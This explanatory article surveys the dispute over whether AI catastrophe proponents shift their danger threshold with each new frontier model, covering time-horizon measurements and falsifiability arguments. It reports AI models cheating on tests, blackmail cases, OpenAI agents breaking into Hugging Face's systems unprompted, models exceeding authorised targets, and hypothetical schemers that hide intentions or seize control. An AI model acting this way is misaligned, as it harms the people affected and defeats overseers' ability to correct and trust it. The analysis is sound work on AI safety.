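# Does the AI danger threshold move each time a new frontier model arrives?

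## What the dispute is about

Some people who study artificial intelligence argue that a sufficiently advanced AI system would probably kill everyone or take control of the world for good. AI companies have released one stronger system after another, and neither outcome has followed. Critics count each uneventful release as evidence against the argument, and they say its proponents avoid that evidence by placing the danger a little further ahead every time. The proponents reply that they tied the danger to a level of ability that no system has reached, so they expected these releases to be uneventful.

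Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger developed much of the proponents' case at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that was writing about the dangers of advanced AI well before chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares presented the case to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the critics, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have pressed the charge hard. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, so they have a commercial stake in the answer. They are open about this, and their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) begins with the sentence "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world."

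People within each camp disagree with one another. Barnett and colleagues focused their criticism on Yudkowsky because they could find no single text that represents everyone who worries about AI. Paul Christiano, a researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at the testing organisation METR, also take a possible AI takeover seriously, but a successful criticism of Yudkowsky does not necessarily apply to them.

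### Alignment, superintelligence and the danger threshold

Alignment is the effort to make an AI system's goals and conduct match what people want from it. It is hard to guarantee because a modern AI model's goals come from training rather than being written by hand. In training, an automatic procedure adjusts an enormous number of internal settings until the model's output scores better on some measure. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the resulting preferences are close to impossible to predict and very unlikely to match ours. Barnett and colleagues think training shapes a model much more reliably than that.

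A superintelligence is an AI better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. The danger threshold is the level of ability above which a misaligned AI could defeat human attempts to stop it. An AI might cross this threshold without being superintelligent, since it could beat its overseers while still being worse than some humans at, say, writing novels. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the threshold as a gap between a before and an after. Before it, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, so engineers can fail, learn and try again. After it, an AI that tries to kill everyone will succeed, so the engineers' method must work the first time. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the crossing would be so abrupt. Critics are exasperated in large part because, on Yudkowsky and Soares's account, any model that people are still alive to argue about falls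 before the gap.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A generation is a major step in ability, which people count either by version name, so that GPT-4 and GPT-5 are one generation apart, or by a tenfold rise in training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. The two counts may not match. Anyone who says that the danger always lies "one generation ahead" should specify which they mean, because the gap between named generations alone has ranged from thirteen months to nearly three years.

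### Misuse and loss of control

The term "AI risk" covers two kinds of harm, and the dispute concerns only one of them. Misuse is harm that people do with an AI, such as a criminal using a model to write an attack on a bank. Loss of control is harm from an AI that acts against its operators' wishes. Companies now plan for both. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, quotes the safety document OpenAI published with its newest models. The document lists protections against "malicious misuse by human actors" and, separately, against "unauthorized, misaligned model behavior". Outside testers make the same distinction. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR examined GPT-5 before release to assess whether that model, or models soon after it, posed a risk of "catastrophic loss of control". METR judged that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming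 on purpose, though it also caught the model cheating many times.

A model can have dangerous abilities without being inclined to seize control. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on its own scale. That rating describes what the model can do, not whether it would try to seize control of anything, so it does not prove the extinction argument. Calling every model so far "harmless" would also be an overstatement. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. This was a kind of loss of control, though it fell very far short of a catastrophe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement later reported a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. By the company's own figures, the earlier GPT-5.6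 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and Astra never did.

So "no catastrophe" is the accurate description of the record up to November 2026, and "no harm" is not.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

The models at issue have changed a great deal since 2019, and one measure follows them most of the way. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR, where they worked, gets the number in steps. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI model on the same tasks, six times each. Then it fits a curve on which the model's chance of success p falls as the human time t rises:

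log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log t

The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, so that log t = a/b. It measures how hard a task is rather than how long the AI works, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary of METR's figures. The essay *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* says it was "barely able to fumble its way through a coherent paragraph". GPT-3 came out in 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. METR (2026) re-measured GPT-4 on a larger set of tasks and put its horizon at about three and a half minutes. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and its horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes when METR first tested it. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. Faisal (2026),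 in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that it can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. An increase from two seconds to forty hours is roughly sixteen doublings.

The early and late readings in that series come from different task sets. METR carried only 14 of its 33 measured models over to the larger task set in January 2026. It left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly because it would have had to rework the software through which a model uses tools. The highest readings are even less reliable. In May 2026 METR posted a notice on its page of readings, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The problem had been visible for some months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the reading for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about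 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR released a new version with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in their title that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure". The Astra figure comes from the new version and is not limited by the 16-hour ceiling, but according to Faisal, the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. He puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, compared with the seven months METR first reported.

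Outsiders have examined how far to trust the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while an individual model's horizon could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a bigger problem for anyone who counts doublings, which is that tasks hardly get harder for AI models between about two and thirty minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started near the bottom of the two-to-thirty-minute range, so its immediate successors probably improved less than their horizons suggest.

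AI agents also do worse on ordinary work than on well-defined tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This suggests that agents succeed about half the time on real research tasks that take a person around two or three hours, far less than a working week. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

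By late November, OpenAI had followed Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Mowshowitz's weekly digest *AI #196* also lists Google's Gemini Neon among the recent releases. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's general index of ability, but neither met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

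METR's scale measures how well a model does well-specified technical work, while the danger threshold concerns what an AI could do against people who are trying to stop it. The two are surely related, but METR's data don't show how many hours of time horizon would amount to a world-ending AI.

### Three questions that people run together

Dated statements can show whether anyone named a specific model as dangerous. If a proponent wrote in 2022 that GPT-4 would end the world, the threshold moved when that didn't happen. If the same person wrote that some future system above a certain ability would end the world, GPT-4's good behaviour doesn't contradict that prediction.

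Forecasts of dates complicate the question, because a date can change while the level of ability considered dangerous stays the same. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the most extreme fears once concerned a time perhaps a decade away and now concern the next few years. It quotes Christiano, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, who sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government. The magazine notes that he is an outlier even among the worried. His forecast is unusually exact about time but names no model, and six months without such an event would not refute a "reasonable chance".

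**Does a harmless model count as evidence?** The archive can't settle this question, which depends on what the proponents' theory implies about systems below the threshold. If the theory implies that weak models will behave well, their good behaviour is not evidence against it. Barnett and colleagues answer that a theory with testable predictions only about future superintelligent systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". The proponents are also not entirely consistent in setting today's models aside. Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour because companies train chatbots to seem friendly, but they cite cases of blackmail and cheating by current models as what their theory would predict. There may be a good reason to weigh bad behaviour more heavily than good, but they need to give it.

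One dispute is whether language models refuted a claim MIRI's writers made before chatbots, that value specification is difficult. Value specification, also called value identification, is the problem of giving a machine a function that correctly identifies which outcomes humans would judge good or bad. Knowing what humans value is different from caring about it, in the sense that those values govern the system's own choices. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4's sensible answers to moral questions made specification look easier than MIRI's writers had said. He noted at the top that he was not accusing MIRI of thinking AIs would fail to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about them. Whether he read the older texts correctly is still in dispute.

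Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. If no proponent ever named a particular model, then proponents did not move the threshold, but critics may still be right that years of well-behaved systems should lower estimates of the danger. If Barnett is right about value specification, then MIRI's writers made one part of the problem sound harder than it was. That alone does not show where they placed the danger, because a system that knows what people want may still not care.

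Barnett ended his post by saying that whether MIRI had been mistaken ten years earlier did not really matter, and that what its people argue now matters far more.

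## The critics' case that the danger is always one model ahead

The critics' strongest charge is that the proponents never said, before any of the releases since 2019, what a model would have to do, or fail to do, for them to lower their estimate of the danger. This charge does not depend on anyone having named a particular model as the deadly one. A theory gains no support from releases that could not have counted against it. Barnett and colleagues describe the proponents' theory as one that "only ever explains data after the fact, never making clear predictions in advance".

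### Three versions of the charge

People who make this complaint can mean any of three things, and each needs its own kind of proof.

One version of the charge is that someone warned of catastrophe from a certain model and, when none followed, said the same of its successor. A critic can establish this with two dated quotations. Barnett and colleagues don't try to, and their essay quotes no warning by Yudkowsky or Soares that a named model would kill people. In an online discussion of the essay, Jan Kulveit remarked that Yudkowsky and Soares "do not claim ChatGPT 5.2 will kill everyone or anything like ...".

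**Nobody has specified a measurable threshold.** Yudkowsky and Soares define the danger threshold by what an AI could do once it had crossed it. That definition may be correct, but it gives no measurable level to look for beforehand. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, asked in a 2023 essay what would falsify the hypothesis and how anyone would know they were entering the danger zone. Proponents can answer the first question by saying that the hypothesis would be falsified if an AI plainly could overpower humanity and, left to itself, did not. The second question is harder, because that observation would come too late to serve as a warning.

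Tristan Katz, a commenter whom the proponents have largely persuaded, treats the lack of a numerical threshold as part of the warning. He says we shouldn't expect to know where the point of no return lies, so we should stop well before it. That rule is sensible for someone who already believes such a point exists, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether it does, and no model released so far could have shown the rule to be mistaken.

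**Critics allege that proponents reinterpret their old claims to fit how chatbots turned out.** In this account, the claims conflict with the outcome as readers first understood them, but not under the meaning proponents now give them. The main example is the 2023 dispute over value specification. Barnett and colleagues raise this only as a possibility, writing that either proponents are reinterpreting their past claims or the claims were always vague enough to accommodate anything, and the result is the same.

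A critic can say that a given sentence of Yudkowsky's was vague from the start or that somebody later reinterpreted it, but not both. If it was vague, nobody needed to reinterpret it, and the complaint is really that it never specified the level. If somebody did reinterpret it, it once had definite content that evidence contradicted, so the theory was falsifiable after all.

Critics also disagree about whether anything has moved. Yarrow Bouchard, who helped bring the Mechanize essay to more readers, objects that MIRI's core views date from about 2005 and have not changed in response to deep learning. Bouchard adds that the philosopher Will MacAskill and the editor Clara Collier both thought the 2025 book was not updated enough. Yudkowsky answered a related remark by saying that he had sharply changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001, after planning to build advanced AI as fast as possible, he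 decided that alignment might be a problem. In the early 2020s, he declared that technical work on alignment would not finish in time. These changes show that he can change his mind, but both were towards more worry, so they do not show that good news about AI has ever changed it.

### The argument of Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu

The Mechanize essay treats Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of minds with preferences unlike ours as a claim about what a training method produces. Companies already use that method, so Barnett and colleagues reason that the theory should imply something about existing models that people can check.

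The critics write that it "would be unreasonable" to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They ask only that the theory have some support from evidence and make testable predictions about earlier systems. In the book's main chapter on misalignment, they find a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens watching the Earth, more than 1,400 words about an invented company that trains an AI called Mink, and almost no research on real models. An online appendix does list cases of real models behaving badly, but the critics don't count them because they read that behaviour as human rather than alien.

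Barnett and colleagues also observe that millions of people use AIs every day, in situations that training never covered and often with new tools, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. They say the theory would "most naturally predict" such plotting.

The claim that the theory predicts plotting by today's AIs is hard to reconcile with the complaint that it is unfalsifiable. If the theory does predict this, it makes a testable prediction about earlier systems, and the prediction's failure suggests that the theory is wrong, whereas an unfalsifiable theory never predicted plotting, so the absence of plots isn't evidence against it. The two complaints are consistent only if proponents used to predict plots from weak models and then dropped that prediction, and Barnett and colleagues quote nobody who did.

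In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a passage-by-passage rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, S.K. denies that the theory implies AIs should already be plotting. No existing model could survive without people or take over from them, so a model that tried would gain nothing, and AIs that don't believe they can win may never bother to try. This is a good answer to the observation, but it comes close to conceding the critics' point. If a hostile AI and a friendly one behave alike until the hostile one can win, good behaviour below the threshold can never show which one we have.

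### The colleague who brings cookies

Yudkowsky and Soares discount good behaviour partly because training makes chatbots seem friendly. They also argue that many different goals could make an AI act nicely, and that most of those goals turn out badly once a powerful AI pursues them without restraint.

Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say this of anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous, or he may mean to poison everyone. Many goals could lead a person to share food, and one could even claim that most of them are not generous. But nobody throws the cookies away, because nothing specific suggests that he is a poisoner.

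The comparison works against an argument that only counts possible goals, because the number of motives one can imagine behind an act has no bearing on how likely each one is. To conclude that an AI will probably have a bad goal because most possible goals are bad, Yudkowsky and Soares need a further argument that training picks among the possible goals more or less blindly.

The cookie analogy works less well as a picture of the whole situation. People eat a coworker's cookies because coworkers have long brought in food and almost never poisoned anyone. Nobody has a comparable record for AI models. The coworker's employer also didn't train him to bake. If an agency had corrected its staff thousands of times until every one of them brought cookies, the cookies would mainly show that the agency was thorough. Some of the staff might also be kind, but you couldn't tell which ones from their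 baking.

The proponents' argument requires only that an AI's reasons for being nice would lead to terrible results if it had far more power. The AI doesn't have to be plotting now, and even sincere niceness gives no assurance about what it would do with that power. Katz similarly says that a single superintelligent human would be a high risk too, simply because that person's preferences would differ from his own.

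Critics can fix the comparison by looking at behavior that models weren't trained for. Barnett and colleagues point to behavior in unfamiliar situations and with new tools, which is better evidence than polite conversation. How much better depends partly on whether models can tell when people are testing them. S.K. thinks the best models probably can.

S.K. gives a different answer to the cookies passage itself, supposing that companies will train models less and less for helpfulness and more and more for success at tasks. If so, present training might not have gone far enough to produce a dangerous character. S.K. takes the idea from *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop. Whether or not the idea is right, people could test it on each new model, and Barnett and colleagues say they want claims of this kind. S.K. offers it only as a supposition, though, and does not claim that Yudkowsky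 and Soares are committed to it.

### Support from outside AI

Yudkowsky and Soares also try to support their theory with evidence from evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, and it produced peacocks with enormous tails and people who love ice cream, which an observer could hardly have predicted. They expect AI training to produce similar surprises.

Barnett and colleagues therefore have to show that the analogy between evolution and AI training fails. They argue that natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train AI models, adjusts all of a model's settings directly. In their view, it is more like a person's upbringing. Someone raised in a culture where everybody thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will reliably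 come to think so too.

S.K. answers that upbringing often fails to govern how people behave, and gives extramarital sex as the obvious example. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worry about AI, a pseudonymous commenter called nonn made a more technical objection in a discussion of Barnett and colleagues' work. Nonn argued that being able to adjust every setting is different from controlling what the settings produce together. Engineers choose a fairly simple measure of success and a simple rule for updating the settings, and nonn points out that both would easily fit into DNA.

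The dispute over the evolution argument is unsettled, but it is an ordinary disagreement about evidence. That somewhat weakens the most memorable line in the Mechanize essay, that the proponents' method is closer to theology than to science. Barnett and colleagues spend several paragraphs giving reasons why the evolution argument is wrong, which they could not do if facts had no bearing on it.

### The 2024 exchange over novel predictions

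Barnett had made the same complaint under his own name well before the essay. When MIRI published a communications strategy in 2024 explaining why it wanted to shut down frontier AI development, he commented that its researchers "rarely provide any novel predictions about what will happen before AI doom". He put the chance of doom this century below 20%, and understood several people at MIRI to put it above 80% unless the world paused. He argued that anyone whose understanding justified that much confidence should be able to use it to make nearer-term predictions that others could check.

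Yudkowsky's usual answer is that endpoints can be easier to predict than the path to them. Barnett called this a cop-out, and other participants defended it with examples. Climate scientists can say something about 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. Chemists can often name the final state of a reaction more easily than the stages in between. Someone who plays Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, can't foresee its moves but knows who will win. Barnett accepted the chemistry example because theory and experiment have established where reactions settle, but he said nobody had established anything similar for AI. He thought the chess example assumes what it should prove, namely that all humans form one player, all AIs form the other, and only one side can win.

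A different participant gave what may be the fairest version of the critics' demand. People who can foresee an endpoint can usually foresee some things on the way to it. A climate forecast for 2100 comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes will find it before then, even if she can't say what colour it is. By that standard, nobody should ask the proponents to predict everything about the next model, but it is reasonable to ask for a prediction that their theory implies and rival theories deny.

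Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who describes his views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme, objected to the word "unfalsifiable". He argued that an observation tests a theory only against a rival that predicts something different. If MIRI and the optimists both expect models below the threshold to behave tolerably well, then good behaviour from those models can't favour either theory, and the optimists' theory is as untested as MIRI's. Another participant disagreed that the two were equivalent, because no number of uneventful days can disprove the claim that an event will happen some day, while the event itself would disprove the claim that it never will. Kokotajlo replied that each uneventful day is slight evidence against the first claim, so the evidence against it can slowly accumulate.

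Barnett also said he would not call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, since Kokotajlo had published detailed predictions for the next several years. Barnett objects to how MIRI in particular argues, so a person can accept much of the proponents' case and still satisfy him. Kokotajlo partly agreed, saying he thought he and Barnett both had a more concrete forecasting record than Yudkowsky, though he rated MIRI above the average intellectual in this respect.

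Some defenders credit MIRI with one successful prediction, that AI systems would find ways to score well without doing what their designers wanted. In the discussion of Barnett and colleagues, Bouchard denied that this was new. A 1998 paper describes a simulated cyclist that earned rewards for riding towards a goal and lost nothing by riding away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The example shows that researchers knew of the problem before MIRI existed. But requiring that nobody knew of the problem before is a demanding test of originality. A fault in a toy simulation might well have vanished from large general models, so anyone who predicted that it would persist was taking some risk.

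### Critics with other starting points

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, approached the question in 2024 through forecasting, and their objection doesn't depend on anyone having been evasive. A trustworthy probability needs a record of similar events, a well-tested theory, or forecasters whose earlier estimates can be scored. They think none of these exists for extinction by AI. They conclude that governments should not base policy on such numbers and should prefer measures that do good even if the risk is negligible. This objection is broader than the Mechanize argument because it applies as much to a cautious estimate of 5% as to Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

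The argument that nobody can know the size of the risk also undermines low estimates. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the forum, puts the chance that one agent comes to dominate all others within ten years below 0.001%, and he admits that the figure is a guess. One could just as well ask for measures that would help if the risk is high.

*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, by a contributor to the same forum who leans towards optimism, accepts the falsifiability point and describes two ways a proponent can dismiss contrary evidence. The proponent can say that a future superintelligence will be so unlike today's language models that their good behaviour is irrelevant, or that the models only seem well-behaved and are deceiving us. The contributor thinks a full understanding of a model's inner workings might expose deception, but that this is a very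 high bar and would not address the first argument.

The same contributor also rejects a related charge from Barnett and Erdil, who find it suspicious that people who worry about AI reach one conclusion by so many different arguments. Erdil observes that economists, by contrast, mostly give the same few reasons why tariffs are bad. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* replies that economists have enormous amounts of data on tariffs. It also cites Shane Legg, who predicted in 2009 that human-level AI would arrive by about now, without foreseeing the technique that would bring it closest. A conclusion that people keep after dropping their original arguments can look like a moving target, but it can also be correct for reasons its early defenders didn't have.

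### Replies on the forum, and the difficulty of betting

Much of the forum discussion of Barnett and colleagues was about the two sides' financial interests, which have no bearing on whether the theory predicts anything. Nick Laing found Barnett and colleagues' arguments reasonable but, given their commercial stake, struggled to believe they were made in good faith. Bouchard answered that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that donors would probably stop giving if the two announced that the risk was low. Barnett thought it very unlikely that money had influenced Yudkowsky's views. He said he stood to profit far more than Yudkowsky did, but had been expressing his doubts since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. His 2024 comment under MIRI's strategy supports him on the dates.

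David Manheim objected in April 2026 that Barnett and colleagues would accept only empirical evidence, and another reply, by nonn, explained why that might be unfair. nonn argued that the relevant behaviour either won't appear until systems are very capable or will be trivially easy to counter before then, and that when researchers do provoke it in a laboratory, critics call the experiment artificial. If a person can already work out how an AI might deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry that a much cleverer AI could do it.

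An argument from logic can show that a disaster is possible without any test on present models. That is enough for concern, but MIRI claims much more. Barnett made this distinction in 2024, when he agreed that superintelligence could be dangerous but objected to the claim that doom was more than 80% likely. To show that disaster is nearly certain, every step of the argument must be nearly certain, and it is fair to ask how anyone knows that.

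Betting would require both sides to state their expectations in advance, but attempts to arrange bets have mostly achieved little. In the comments on MIRI's 2024 end-of-year update, Bensinger disagreed with a commenter who had tried and failed to agree on a bet with Soares. The commenter also complained that Christiano's efforts to bet with Yudkowsky had ended in a wager on when AI would solve a mathematics olympiad challenge, which seemed to have little to do with extinction.

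Bets on AI catastrophe are hard to arrange, partly because a person who expects one can't enjoy the winnings. When Grilo offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, nonn pointed out that money would be useless if everyone was dead, or if AI had made everyone rich. They then outlined a bet in which Grilo would pay $1,000 immediately, and nonn would pay back twice that sum, adjusted for stock market growth, if the world was still running normally at the end of 2034. In May 2026 nonn liked the outline but put off the details, and Grilo was still asking in late June. The terms set a date and an outcome but no level of AI ability, so the bet would test how soon nonn expects the danger but not the threshold.

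## The proponents' case that the danger was tied to an ability

The proponents reply that their claim is conditional and not tied to a particular model or date. They say that if people use anything like present methods to build an AI able to defeat humanity, it will do so. To refute this, someone would need to find an AI that could defeat humanity but left people in charge. No model released so far has had that ability, so none is a counterexample.

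The proponents don't get credit for predicting the uneventful releases either, because the optimists expected them too. In the 2024 exchange over novel predictions, a participant less pessimistic than Yudkowsky expected a fairly safe AI to arrive before any deadly one, and gave the example of a "GPT6" that could do many office jobs pretty well. The participant wondered whether being right about this would make anybody take their worries more seriously. It probably shouldn't, but it does protect them from the charge of having changed their story.

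The claim also covers only a takeover. It doesn't imply that weaker models will behave well or badly in smaller matters, so whether a weaker model cheats on a test is not evidence against it.

### What Yudkowsky said, and when

Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* on 6 June 2022, nearly six months before ChatGPT and nine months before GPT-4, so he could not have written its description of the danger to explain why those releases turned out harmless. The essay is a numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with human-level ability across most fields, to be lethal. In the third item, he says that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at a dangerous level of intelligence, and he describes that level by what an AI could do. Such an AI might get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to assemble the ingredients of a molecular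 machine. It might hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself, or manipulate people through any channel that lets it exchange messages with them. Yudkowsky adds that people can learn a good deal from weaker AIs first, because mistakes with those aren't fatal.

*AGI Ruin* argues that no weak, safe AI could stop somebody else from building a deadly one, and it uses GPT-4 as an example. Yudkowsky wrote that setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to make scientifically literate arguments "will be cool" but wouldn't prevent Facebook's AI researchers from destroying the world six months later. This was a passing jibe about a model whose abilities he didn't know, and hardly a careful forecast, but it is difficult to reconcile with the idea that he expected GPT-4 to destroy the world.

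In February 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky appeared on Bankless, a podcast mostly about cryptocurrency. According to the *Full Transcript*, the hosts asked how worried people should be about ChatGPT itself, and he said "Zero". He argued that users kept finding prompts that got better work out of the model, but that each discovery improved it only slightly, and taking over the world would need a very large improvement. He added that ChatGPT made mistakes at predicting the next line a human would write, which was what its training had mostly rewarded. He took this as a sign that the abilities it didn't show were absent rather than hidden. He thought the danger would come when some future laboratory's AI crossed "a critical threshold", the most obvious being the ability to write the next AI.

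ChatGPT had been public for almost three months by the time of the interview, so calling it harmless was not much of a prediction. The interview is better evidence for the threshold, which he described a month before GPT-4 came out.

Later that year, on the podcast Conversations with Coleman, the host Coleman Hughes asked why AI would destroy us when ChatGPT seemed so nice. Yudkowsky answered that it was "quite unlikely to kill everyone in its present state" and that the question was where rising abilities would lead. He also called for an international ban on training AIs more powerful than GPT-4. Someone who doesn't know at what level of ability AI becomes dangerous may reasonably want to stop at the current level, though a listener could easily take the proposal to mean that the next model would be deadly. But a person who makes the same proposal every year will always draw the line just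 past the newest model, and to an outsider this looks a lot like moving the threshold. Yudkowsky talked about lowering the limit over time, because better algorithms would let people train dangerous AIs with less computing power.

The blogger Scott Alexander discussed the same idea in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (1 March 2023), two weeks before GPT-4's release. He attributes to OpenAI's defenders the argument that AI "doesn't become dangerous until some specific point" and that GPT-4 "probably won't hurt anyone", so the company may as well keep building chatbots for now. People sometimes mistakenly cite these lines as the view of those who worry about AI. The worried side doesn't dispute the premise, but objects that harmless chatbots "burn timeline", since each success speeds up research and brings the dangerous point closer. A release can therefore alarm them even if they think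 the model itself is safe. Alexander reports that forecasters on Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031 in a year, though he suspected that they had overreacted. The new date would leave alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty.

### Before and after

To support the conditional claim, proponents need a reason to think that engineers would fail with a powerful AI after years of practice on weaker ones. Yudkowsky and Soares's main reason is the gap between "before" and "after", explained further in *A Closer Look at Before And After*, part of their book's online supplement. A commenter posted the text on LessWrong beneath *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a critical post by an alignment researcher.

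Their example is a co-worker called Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You might first test whether he abuses power by making him mock dictator of your town. This isn't a very good test, because the townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up or refuse him the job. He can order the army to intimidate parliament only once he is the real dictator. Similarly, an AI that people can safely test doesn't see a realistic chance of killing everyone, while the AI that has to be safe does.

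Engineers could try to get around this by deceiving the AI into thinking its chance had come, or by reading its internal workings to predict what it would do. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that either method depends on a theory of how the AI thinks, and nobody can fully check that theory until the AI really has the chance. If AIs help to design their successors, engineers will also need a theory of how minds change from one generation to the next. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that engineers sometimes succeed in conditions they couldn't test, as with space probes, but argue that those engineers had strong predictive theories and AI researchers have none.

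Yudkowsky had made the core of this argument in 2022. *AGI Ruin* warns that some problems may not show up at safe levels of intelligence, or may come back after a first fix. To estimate roughly how many would stay hidden, he supposed, for lack of better information, that an AI deliberately looking better behaved than it is comes about halfway in the order in which problems appear. About half of the problems would then still lie ahead when researchers first saw this one. The supposition could be badly wrong, but it implies that catching a deceptive model wouldn't show that researchers had already seen the worst problems.

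The argument shows why good test results are less reassuring for AI than for bridges, but not that the methods will fail. A commenter beneath the non-review pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions doesn't always matter. Yudkowsky and Soares also have to claim that this change matters, and they base that claim on their views about training.

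### The continuum objection

Barnett and colleagues question why anyone should expect a sharp division between before and after. They offer Microsoft as something in between, because it would be hard to shut off but could not easily wipe out humanity. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, when they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, while people watch for problems and correct them. Similarly, they argue that many generations of genetic enhancement might produce people who could defeat everyone else, but we wouldn't say that humanity had only one try at making the technology safe. They also cite OpenAI's experience from GPT-1 to GPT-5, when it made its models much more controllable by releasing them, finding faults and patching them.

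*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, by an alignment researcher, adds that AI abilities are uneven, so different skills will pass the human level at different times, and that people will also have AIs to help with defence and research. The researcher finds it especially implausible that AIs would hide bad intentions perfectly while still failing at many other tasks. If the project ends badly, the researcher expects we will have "had many shots and missed them all".

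Yudkowsky and Soares's own reply about slow progress is poor. They write that if you tried to enslave young dragons, it would hardly matter how quickly they grew, because the adults would roast you together. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether a slow childhood would make them safer. The analogy also assumes that the dragons want to roast their keepers, which is what the two sides disagree about.

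A better reply starts from the definition of the gap, which one commenter on the non-review places between failures that people can observe and learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". Even if progress from one side to the other is smooth, the methods still have to work on the far side. An AI's best course of action can also change abruptly while its abilities grow smoothly. Suppose its chance of winning a fight with humanity rises steadily from 10% to 95%. If it wants control, it has good reason to wait at 10% and to act at 95%. It might still gamble at 10% if it expected a stronger rival to come along, and people would then get a warning.

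A participant in the discussion of *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* suggests that a misaligned system too weak to win might behave itself while it waits, and quietly influence the design of later systems so that they share its aims. The participant concedes that gradual progress gives more warning, because some of the weaker systems would presumably turn on people too early.

These points weaken the Microsoft comparison but don't refute it. Microsoft has to answer to customers, courts and employees, and we know from long experience how it behaves under those restraints. We know much less about how it would behave if nobody could restrain it, and testing Bob in a small town has the same problem. Microsoft's example does show that the middle region exists, but the proponents don't have to deny that.

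In the best answer to the objection, another commenter beneath the non-review accepts that ability is a continuum and marks two points on it, X and Y. An AI that is scheming, meaning secretly working against its operators, can reliably hide once its ability passes X. Once AIs reach Y, they could take over if they acted together. Researchers can catch and study schemers only below X. If Y is far above X, the methods they develop must still work on much more capable AIs that they have never caught scheming. The schemers they did catch may also be a poor guide, because an AI that can't hide differs in important ways from one that can.

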